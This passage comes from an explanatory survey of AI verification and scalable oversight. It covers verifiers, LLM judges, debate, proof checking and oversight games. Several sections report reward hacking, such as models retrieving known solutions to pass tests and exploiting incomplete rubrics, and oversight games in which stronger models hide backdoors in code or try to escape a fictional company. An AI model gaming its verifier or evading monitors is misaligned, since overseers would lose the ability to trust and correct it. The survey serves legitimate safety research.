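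The quality of the models' final results, measured against the expert's result, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The same runs therefore give two doubling times, one almost five times as long as the other, depending on whether we measure how quickly a model gets to a good result or how good its final result is. This makes it hard to say what it would mean for two different abilities to follow "the same curve".

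Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that are easy to score, which on its own would make TasteVal weak evidence about hard-to-check work. But they also ran four of the problems with the scoring withheld. The model learned that a hidden score existed but not how the researchers calculated it, and it received no scores along the way. These are the multipliers on those four problems:

| Model | With scores | Without scores | Share that remains |
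|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% |
| Improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.0 | 8-fold | 9-fold | |

Without a verifier, both models did about half as well or worse. The newer model's lead over the older one, however, was about as large as before. This is the pattern one would expect if poor checking lowers the *level* of performance without slowing its *growth*, and it is the most direct comparison available, because the problems are otherwise the same. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant, so a moderate difference in growth could easily have gone unnoticed. (The experts always had the scores, so the right-hand multipliers probably understate how the models would compare with people who had to work without them.)

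The models built their own tests. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for this, but scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test would contain. If newer models are better at making their own verifiers, some of the skill needed for hard-to-check work is improving along with their other skills.

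Other parts of taste have lagged. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether the result held up. Models have also improved slowly at predicting experimental results. On 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal runs, they have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess (that the next score will equal the last one) and the best accuracy that chance variation allows. If the trend continues, they won't close 90% of it until around October 2030. These predictions are easy to check against the actual score, so difficulty of checking can't fully explain the slow progress. But a developer that wanted to train models on them would have to pay for many experiments.

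Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, so this may reflect the limits of 40 hours on one chip more than the models' lack of originality. Poor verification doesn't explain it either, since nearly any new idea that worked would have raised the score. In mathematics, where a model can also check whether an idea works, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture did contain a new construction.

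TasteVal starts after someone has chosen the problem, and choosing a problem well is harder to check than solving it. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests this choice in AI safety research by measuring how often a model prefers the same research proposals as experts do. It contains 92 pairs of proposals, selected because people tend to agree on which is better, and Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. With so few pairs, a score of 77% would have a margin of error of about 9 points in either direction, so TASTE can detect a large improvement between two generations of models but not a modest one. The experts may also be wrong about which projects will prove useful.

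*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) instead grades a model's judgement against outcomes. It takes moments when an agent could have gone in either of two directions, runs both to completion and compares the results. A model that sees only the situation before the choice then has to predict which direction did better, and its score is the share of predictions it gets right. This works for decisions whose benefits appear within one project, such as writing clean code that makes later changes easier. Testing a choice between two research programmes this way would require someone to carry out both.

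## Building automatic verifiers that improve with the models they check

The third premise of the bottleneck argument is that verifiers improve more slowly than the models they check. How fast verifiers improve depends partly on how much work developers put into them, and several teams have recently tried to make them improve faster.

*The Verification Horizon* sets out three criteria for a verifier used in training. *Scalability* means that it can score work cheaply enough to use millions of times. *Faithfulness* means that the score reflects what the user actually wants. *Robustness* means that the score stays faithful on unusual work, including work by a model that is training to raise it. The Qwen Team thinks that each of the usual verifiers falls short on one of these:

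| Verifier | Scalable? | Faithful? | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of what the user wants | Relatively |
| LLM judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model learns to exploit it |
| Human expert | No | Yes | Yes |

Rating LLM judges as faithful seems generous. The Center for AI Safety built a judge for freelance projects, and it accepted more than twice as many of the newest models' projects as people did. But a judge can at least assess anything a user might care about, such as whether a web page looks good, while a test covers only what its author thought to include.

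Faithfulness is also hard to achieve because, as the Qwen Team points out, people often can't say everything they want until they see a result that lacks some of it.

### The Qwen Team's four verifiers

For bug fixes, the Qwen Team kept the usual tests and added two checks, including a quality judge that explores each task before training and rejects it if the instructions are unclear or the tests don't match them. Faulty tasks were much more common among those a model never solved, so some apparent limits on ability were really faults in the verifier.

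The other check is a monitor that reads the record of each attempt. Tests check only the finished code, so they can't distinguish a repair the model worked out from one it found. In one analysis, the model retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts, and those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Training would therefore tend to encourage retrieval. The monitor lowers the reward when it finds a shortcut on its list. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent searches new attempts for other shortcuts, and those that recur go on the list.

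The team trained a model with and without the monitor and tested both versions on three sets of software bugs. These are the average results:

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests using a known shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points while the share of clean solutions rose by 20, so a developer who looked only at the test results would have picked the worse model.

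However, the monitor used in training also determined which solutions counted as clean. If the model learned a shortcut that the monitor doesn't detect, solutions using it would count as clean. The reviewing agent reduces this risk because it also looks at attempts that passed without setting off the monitor, but a separate audit of the clean solutions would be better evidence.

For web pages, the team compared judges given only code and screenshots with an interactive judge, which scores a recording of the page in use. To make the recording, a model plans clicks and other actions, and a program carries them out in a browser. Training against the simpler judges made the code longer and longer, while the interactive judge gave better results without this growth. When the team used the interactive judge to select the best of four attempts for further training, the model's score in a human evaluation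 rose from 78 to 84.

The team's measurements of a simpler rubric-based judge show why accuracy is hard to summarise. The judge ranked eight models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Errors on single pages largely average out in a ranking of models, but they matter in training, which uses each page's score.

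The third verifier is the user. A model labelled Alibaba engineers' reactions in 535,737 exchanges with a coding assistant as positive, negative or neutral. Only 3.5% were positive and 20% were negative, since people tend to complain about bad work but move on when it is good. The team then trained a model to make the approved work more likely and the rejected work less likely. It solved 28.1% of the tasks on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8% for a model that imitated all the recorded work equally. This method uses checking that people already do, but they can only complain about mistakes they notice.

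For whole software projects, the team used an agent that turns the description into a checklist, tests the program and grades it. Early versions often read the code without running it, repaired bugs before grading, or made excuses for failed tests. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four projects in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%. Adding even more rules lowered the share to 59.6%.

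This agent helped less than extra data did. Training on 9,139 examples it approved gave a score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a random sample of the same size. Training on all 19,050 examples without using the agent gave 24.8.

### More computation for checking

A developer can also improve verification by spending more computing power on each check. An LLM judge assigns a probability to every possible grade but normally reports only one grade. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* averages over all the grades instead:

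$$\text{score} = \sum_g p(g)\,g$$

Suppose a judge grades answers from 1 to 5. It gives one answer a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and another a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4. If the judge reports the most likely grade, both answers get a 5. If it reports the average instead, they get 4.9 and 4.6, so the first ranks higher.

In one test, a judge made 100 comparisons of two attempts to speed up a database query, only one of which was correct. When it reported a single grade from 1 to 5, it scored the correct attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. With averaging, it was right 69 times and wrong 31 times, and with a 20-point scale it was right 77 times. Breaking the original ties with a coin flip would have given about 56 right choices, so the gain is real but smaller than the jump from 12 to 77 suggests.

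Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised accuracy on pairs of attempts from 74.7% to 77.5%. Splitting the question into three criteria, such as whether the output has the right form, raised accuracy to 78.3%, compared with about 76% for any one criterion alone.

In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each command-line task in the Terminal-Bench V2 benchmark. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and a perfect choice among the five would have succeeded 92.1% of the time. The attempts the verifier chose succeeded 86.5% of the time, which is 38% of the possible improvement. The verifier used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model than GPT-5.5, which shows that a verifier can be useful without being as capable as the model it checks.

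The method did less well in an outside test on reports, spreadsheets and other office work. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash as both generator and verifier. Averaging over grades raised the mean score from 47.2 to 49.5. Always choosing the best of ten attempts would have raised it to 62.7, so the method achieved about 15% of the possible improvement.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by giving the verifier tools to check claims against the source files. One part of their system settles claims on which the attempts disagree. Another looks for errors in the claims the attempts share, because these are often wrong too. When ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 all agreed on a value in one benchmark, the value was wrong 34% of the time. With Gemini, using the system to choose an attempt raised the mean score to 51.6, and correcting the chosen attempt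 raised it to 53.4.

Errors shared across attempts remained hard to find. On that benchmark, the system's choices scored 6.1 points above the average attempt when the attempts gave different answers, but only 0.6 points above when they gave the same one. In about 70% of the shared errors that the verifier missed, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result but overlooked a mistake in a later step.

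The same team also let the verifier rewrite its checking instructions after seeing where it had failed. On new tasks, the revised instructions beat the original human-written ones by 6.8 points on one benchmark and 3.7 on another. The verifier improved without changes to the model's weights, but it needed tasks with known grades to learn from.

Another way to use more computation is to combine many weak verifiers. This works better if the more accurate ones get more weight, but measuring their accuracy normally requires many labelled answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Weaver, which estimates accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree.

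A simplified example shows how verifiers' accuracies can be worked out from how often they agree. Suppose half of all answers are right, and three verifiers make independent mistakes and are equally accurate on right and wrong answers. A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. If all three do better than chance, only one set of accuracies fits: 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C. Now suppose A accepts an answer that B and C reject. A majority vote would reject it, but weighting the verdicts by these accuracies gives odds of 9 × 1/4 × 2/3 = 1.5 that it is right, or a 60% chance.

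Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 reward models and LLM judges, and found that weighting them by accuracy could beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. Weaver itself needed only about five to ten labelled questions. When used to choose among answers by Llama 3.3 70B, it averaged 87.7% on a set of reasoning and mathematics tests, about the same as OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. The team then trained a much smaller model to imitate Weaver's scores. The smaller model kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation needed for verification by up to 99.97%.

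Weaver's weak point is its assumption that verifiers make mistakes independently. Iyengar found that many LLM judges accept the same wrong answers. If two verifiers make the same mistakes, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are, and Weaver gives them too much weight. Weaver's results also come from selecting among answers, which requires a less robust verifier than training a model against it does.

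### Training the verifier alongside the generator

Reinforcement learning on final answers doesn't teach a model to write proofs, because a correct answer can come from faulty reasoning and many theorems have no numerical answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a verifier for proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, then used it to train a proof generator.

Mathematicians first graded a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier learned to list the problems in a proof and then predict its grade. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the predicted grade and the mathematicians' grade.

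Under this reward, a verifier that gave a flawed proof the right grade earned full marks even if it had invented the flaw it reported. The team therefore asked experts to grade the verifier's reports too, and trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the reported problems were real and justified the grade. Including the meta-verifier's score in the reward raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the grades less accurate. The meta-verifier also produced those quality scores, so they are weaker evidence than new expert grades would be.

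The generator had to write a proof and then assess it. The proof's grade made up 76% of the reward and the honesty of the assessment made up 24%:

| Proof | Model's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed, for the right reason | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

A model does better if it admits when it can't find a correct proof, and better still if it notices a flaw and fixes it before finishing.

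As the generator improved, the errors in its proofs became subtler, and grading by hand took longer. The team automated the grading by having the verifier examine each new proof many times. When the verifier reported a problem, the meta-verifier checked the report several times. A proof got a low grade if the meta-verifier confirmed enough reports, and full marks if it confirmed none. The team sent unclear cases to experts or left them out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human grading, and Shao and colleagues report that its grades matched expert judgement well in spot checks.

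The procedure relies on the same idea as Wentworth's opponent, that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. Suppose a verifier finds a certain flaw 10% of the time. If its attempts are independent, the chance that 64 of them all miss the flaw is about 0.1%. But if the verifier cannot recognise the flaw, 64 attempts are no better than one.

On the hardest problems, the finished model wrote and refined many proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Because experts graded these proofs, the results are good evidence that the generator had not simply learned to fool its verifier. This is one of the clearest cases of a verifier keeping up with its generator, at least for contest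 mathematics.

In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the verifier stops improving. They trained one model to both solve mathematics problems and verify solutions, without an answer key. If at least 60% of the model's answers to a problem agreed, the most common answer served as the key for training both skills. If fewer than 40% agreed, the model checked the leading answers by substituting them back into the problem, and skipped the problem if none passed. If agreement was between these thresholds, the model trained only on the most common answer.

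These are the results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on the 2025 AIME:

| Training | Accuracy of one attempt | Coverage with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 31.6% |
| With a frozen verifier | 9.8% | 28.8% |
| With an improving verifier | 18.2% | 47.0% |

Freezing the verifier removed most of the gain in accuracy, and the verifier's error rate rose above 35% as the generator changed. The frozen version also did worse on the other four benchmarks. But part of the difference may have arisen because freezing the verifier also took away the model's practice in checking answers, which Chen and colleagues found makes a model better at reasoning.

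*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to train the generator and verifier together. The paper covers verifiers that check a solution one step at a time. A generator that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step solution about 0.1% of the time. If a perfect verifier makes it retry each wrong step, it needs only about 20 single-step attempts in total to complete the solution.

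A real verifier's verdicts also affect which steps it has to check next. If it wrongly rejects a good step, the generator may try one of a kind that was almost absent from the verifier's training data, and the verifier may then accept a hidden mistake. Balcan and colleagues prove that a verifier trained on a fixed set of examples can therefore accept many more mistakes than one trained on the situations its own decisions create. Their method still needs an expert to point out mistakes, or a small set of correct solutions for each training problem.

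### Rubrics for open-ended work

Most professional work has no answer key and consists of more than a chain of steps. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes training in which an LLM judge scores such work with a rubric. If criterion k has weight w_k, and s_k is 1 when the work meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A rubric for medical advice might give 5 points for mentioning an urgent warning sign, 3 for explaining the treatment and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria would score 7 out of 10. Training with an answer key is equivalent to using a rubric with one criterion: whether the answer is correct.

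Rubrics can also help where answer keys exist. The 2026 survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematics that an answer key would miss. It also describes a project in which training with answer keys for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

A fixed rubric tends to stop helping after a while. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories. With a fixed rubric, the training score rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained version stalled at around 55% to 65%. Training on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, kept improving performance on that criterion, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

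To address this, they added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave the newest one half of the total weight. They also had the judge compare stories in pairs, so it had to choose the better one even when all the stories were good. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators preferred its stories to those of the untrained model 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, the method improved the score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric.

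The judge was a frozen copy of the original model throughout training. Changing what it looked for was enough to keep training useful, so a verifier doesn't always need to become more capable to keep pace with the model it checks. How much each of the two changes helped depended on the benchmark. On one story benchmark, the win rate was 57.5% with a fixed rubric, 69.6% with pairwise comparisons alone and 73.9% with both changes. On HealthBench, where the criteria were easier to check, adding them gradually accounted for most of the gain. On another writing benchmark, Motwani and colleagues found almost no advantage over a fixed rubric (80.9 versus 80.3).

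Better judges don't remove the risk of exploitation, because the rubric may be incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a model that had been trained on medical questions with a strong judge. Leading models that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, the same kind of judges preferred the *untrained* model's answers on 78.4%. Such a large reversal suggests that the rubric left out something important, though it doesn't prove that the answers got worse, because judges without a rubric have their own biases.

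A common way to detect exploitation is to regrade the work with a stronger judge from another model family and count the criteria that only the training judge marks as met. *Rubric Dropout* does this every 20 steps. The method catches mistakes by the training judge but not gaps in the rubric, because two judges that correctly apply the same incomplete rubric will agree. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead planted known biases in a judge, which let them see when a model began to exploit each one.

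*RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects in the rubric before training starts, while *Rubric Dropout* randomly omits some criteria at each step so that the training target varies. When Motwani and colleagues tried random omission on stories, it raised the win rate from 57.5% to 65.7% on one benchmark but lowered it from 61.1% to 55.4% on another. Rubrics allow training on tasks that have no answer key, but someone still has to notice what a rubric fails to cover.

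### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean comes closest to meeting all three of the Qwen Team's criteria. Checking a proof takes little compute, and confident or misleading wording has no effect on the verdict. If the core of Lean works correctly, an accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and any further assumptions the proof declares. This holds however unreliable the proof's author is, so the checker does not need to become more capable as the generator improves.

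The Qwen Team cites Rice's theorem to support the view that verification can never be complete. The theorem extends Turing's result about halting to other questions about a program's behaviour. A proof checker avoids this problem by rejecting any work that comes without a proof.

The main obstacle used to be the labour of writing formal proofs. Models can now do much of that work. For example, Math, Inc.'s system Gauss wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean for the sphere-packing proofs.

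This progress counts against the claim that verification must fall behind, because as models get better at writing formal proofs, they make more of their own work checkable. But the sphere-packing theorems already had human proofs that Gauss could follow, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that Lean can't process every mathematical proof.

Proof checking also suits software, but proofs about programs have been slow to write too. Proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, was correct took about 20 person-years. If models can do most of that work, many more programs could come with proofs.

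### The specification problem

Proving that a program meets its specification doesn't guarantee that it does what the programmer wants, because the specification may be incomplete. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A model could prove that a function that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. If a developer used the incomplete specification as a reward, the model could learn to write functions that return empty lists, and even a perfect proof checker would approve them.

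Mathematical statements can go wrong in less obvious ways. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a theorem about differences may not mean what its author intended. An assumption that nothing satisfies is worse, because any conclusion then follows from it.

How much a person has to read depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, can be stated using only addition, powers and whole numbers. If Lean accepts a proof of that statement, a badly chosen definition in the middle of the proof can't make the result wrong. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, takes more reading because its statement refers to many complicated groups. A reader has to confirm that the formal definitions describe the right ones, but this is still far less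 work than reading the human proof, which runs to thousands of pages.

Proofs about software often establish a much narrower property than the one users want. Suppose a developer proves that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the program's output is correct.

Developers can prove more properties, and models can help write them. But a model that misunderstands the user may put the same misunderstanding into both the specification and the program, and the program will then pass. Nobody has a formal statement of what makes a legal memo or a floor plan good, so a proof checker cannot check one.

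## How a weaker judge can assess a stronger system

Legal memos, floor plans and other work that a proof checker can't handle need a judge who understands them, and developers may run out of judges who understand such work as well as the newest models do. *Scalable oversight* is the search for methods that let a judge assess work beyond its own ability. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or a scientific experiment. People who don't understand the science can't give useful feedback on such a report without help from AI.

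### How many expert labels a weaker judge can save

Developers already use weaker judges to estimate what share of a new model's answers are right, because experts are slow and expensive. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that such a judge can rank models in reverse order. Suppose a judge uses its own answers to true-or-false questions as the answer key, and several newer models get everything right that the judge gets right. The newer models then differ only on the questions the judge got wrong, where it marks right answers as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. In a test with real models, Llama 3 70B correctly answered 79% of the multiple-choice questions in the MMLU benchmark, but using its answers as the key badly scrambled the ranking of ten leading models.

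The usual remedy is to collect a small number of expert labels and use them to correct the judge. If the judge passes 80% of 100,000 answers, but its pass rate on a random sample of 500 is 10 percentage points lower than the experts', the corrected estimate is 90%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor. But its precision depends mainly on the 500 expert labels, because they are the only evidence of how wrong the judge is, and even another million verdicts from the judge would barely improve it.

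The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to prove that the judge can multiply the value of the expert labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. The factor is therefore at most 2, so 500 expert labels plus a judge are worth no more than 1,000 expert labels alone.

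A simple count shows where the limit comes from. Take 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a judge that also makes 100 mistakes. Everything depends on which mistakes it makes. (J is again the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted.)

| The judge's 100 mistakes | ρ² | Value of expert labels multiplied by | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 100 right answers | 0.44 | 1.8 | 0.89 |
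| Rejects 50 right answers, accepts 50 wrong ones | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| Accepts all 100 wrong answers | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Even in the best case, half of the 200 answers that the judge rejects are right, so the developer can't tell from a rejection alone whether an answer is wrong. As the model and the judge both make fewer mistakes, the best case gets closer to 2 without reaching it.

All three judges agree with the experts 90% of the time, so a high agreement rate is weak evidence that a judge is useful. The last column also shows why the theorem does not limit training. The first judge reduces the number of expert labels needed by less than half, but it never accepts a wrong answer, so it would be an excellent verifier to train against.

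Real judges fell short of the limit. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the factor stayed below 2 and was often much lower, except when leading models graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a verdict helped somewhat. Llama 3.1 405B then slightly exceeded a factor of 2 when grading a model about 5% less accurate than itself, but not when grading models at least as good as itself.

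The limit applies when judging is about as hard as answering. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor rises to 20. A panel of weak judges might reach that accuracy. If 21 judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 97% of the time. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves that the error of such a panel falls exponentially as it grows, and that a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the developer can reverse its verdicts. But Iyengar found that LLM judges tend to accept the same wrong answers, so panels are much less promising in practice.

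The theorem also assumes that experts label a random sample. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a way to find out, with fewer expert labels, whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one. The two versions score the same on questions where they agree, so experts need to label only disagreements. If the versions agree on 95% of questions, experts can sample from the other 5%. A judge can make the most suspicious disagreements more likely to be sampled. As long as every disagreement has some chance of selection, a bad judge wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the result.

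Developers can't necessarily collect fewer labels by reusing a correction measured on an older model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction may fit one model better than another, which makes comparisons between models less reliable than estimates for a single model.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving the judge help from a second model. Two models take turns making short statements about a question, up to a fixed limit, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Developers would train the models by having them debate copies of themselves.

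For example, model A might state the total of a ledger with a million entries, when the judge has time to check only a few sums:

1. A splits the ledger into ten blocks and states a subtotal for each. The judge checks that the subtotals add up to the total.
2. Model B picks a block whose subtotal it thinks is wrong.
3. A splits that block into ten smaller ones, and B picks again.
4. After six rounds of splitting, a single entry remains, and the judge looks it up.

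If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong at every level, so B can always lead the judge to a false entry if it has done the sums. If the total and all the subtotals are right, B has no error to find. The judge adds 60 numbers and looks up one entry instead of adding a million numbers. Debate therefore relies on a flaw being easier to confirm than to find, which is the point Wentworth's opponent made.

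Irving and colleagues explain the potential of debate with an analogy to complexity theory. A fast judge who checks a solution supplied by one model can settle questions in NP. If two models debate perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP.

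Suppose a judge must decide whether the first player in a board game can force a win within 20 moves. If the opponent has ten possible replies to each move, a complete proof might have to cover 10²⁰ lines of play. In a debate, model A plays the first player, model B plays the opponent, and the judge watches one game. If the claim is true, a perfect A wins that game whatever B does. The analogy is limited because real models don't play perfectly. If A wins, the judge can't tell from one game whether the win was forced or B made a mistake.

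The same paper reports an experiment with handwritten digits that researchers later tried to reproduce with other models. A judge that saw six random pixels of an image identified 59.4% of the digits. When two debaters chose which six pixels to reveal, it identified 88.9%. This is a large gain for a very weak judge, but the debaters could only reveal real pixels, so they couldn't invent evidence.

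### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In the ledger example, B can do the sums. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose fatal error is very hard to locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

The standard example involves prime numbers. Suppose A claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. B can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but to identify the false claim it would have to find the factor, which neither model can do. If B guesses, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false claim.

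The judge can't solve this by shifting the burden of proof. If B loses whenever it can't name the false step, a dishonest A can win with a well-hidden error, but if A loses whenever B insists there is an error somewhere, an honest A loses every long argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different rules. A still divides its argument into steps, but B now gives a probability that each step is true, so it doesn't have to name the false one. A then picks a step and says whether B's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

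We can think of B's probabilities as betting odds. Say an argument has 20 steps, and B gives each a 95% chance of being true. A can bet on any step, winning 5 points if it is true and losing 95 if it is false. An honest A knows that all 20 steps are true and gains 5 points on every bet. A dishonest A that has hidden one false step too well to find it again can't tell which bet to avoid, so it wins 19 bets in 20, for an average gain of 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 95 = 0. It therefore no longer benefits from hiding the error.

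The new rules come with conditions. If B is 95% sure of each of 20 independent steps, it should be only 36% sure that all of them hold, so small doubts can defeat an honest argument. The proof therefore requires *stability*, meaning that slightly wrong probabilities for the steps don't change the conclusion. Arguments with several independent lines of evidence are more likely to meet this condition than a long chain of steps that must all hold. Irving lists a second requirement, that A knows how to correctly answer the claims that come up. If A reached a true conclusion by intuition, without knowing why it is true, it may be unable to defend it.

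### Games between overseers and stronger models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the gap in ability. They had models play four games in which a "Houdini" tries to get past the oversight of a "Guard". They gave each model an Elo rating in each role. On this scale, which comes from chess, a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven. For general ability, they used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

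They fitted lines to the ratings and used them to estimate how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini with a general rating 400 points higher:

| Game | The Guard's task | What happens as general ability rises | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the killer among six players by discussion and voting | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
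| Backdoor Code | Notice malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so an estimate of 51.7% for debate means that the weaker judge gained almost nothing. Engels and colleagues still consider the result promising, because stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge. They cite earlier studies in which better debaters did improve a judge's accuracy. However, they only prompted existing models to argue, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed training models to win debates, so their experiment is a weak test of the original idea.

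The 10% estimate for Backdoor Code looks worse than the results of the games themselves. Even the strongest Houdinis didn't do much better than 50% against the weakest Guards, so the estimate apparently depends on extending the fitted lines to more capable models. Stronger Houdinis made working backdoors more often, but they weren't better at hiding the ones that worked. This is some evidence against the idea that stronger models' flaws are always subtler, though these backdoors were simple and often obvious to people.

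A weak overseer might do better by working in stages. In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Each gap is smaller, but every stage has to succeed. The formula in the paper shows when this helps. Assume that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and that the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer:

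| Stages | Success if Guards have a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Success if neither side has an advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 23% | Nearly 0% |

Whether a chain of overseers can work depends on whether catching a flaw is easier than hiding one when the two models are equally capable. If it is, four stages work much better than one, but beyond four, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller capability gaps between stages. If it isn't, dividing the work into stages only makes things worse.

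These results are more useful for framing the problem than for forecasting. Engels and colleagues ran only single-stage games and calculated the multi-stage results by assuming the stages were independent. In a real chain of overseers, a flaw that the first missed could make the second untrustworthy.

### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

A developer can also train a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels and hope it outperforms the supervisor. This is plausible because the strong model may already have most of the knowledge it needs, so the labels mainly have to specify the task. If the supervisor's mistakes are random, the simplest pattern in the labels may be the correct one. But if the supervisor consistently makes the same kind of mistake, such as trusting any answer that cites a source, the strong model can learn that too. The difference between random and consistent errors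 matters in reinforcement learning for much the same reason.

In Anthropic's April 2026 study, Claude agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weak supervisor. They recovered 97% of the performance gap between the supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor were 60% accurate and the strong model could reach 90% with correct labels, the agents' methods would bring it to about 89%, compared with about 67% for those of the two human researchers. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared their findings with one another. The computing cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 per hour of the agents' work.

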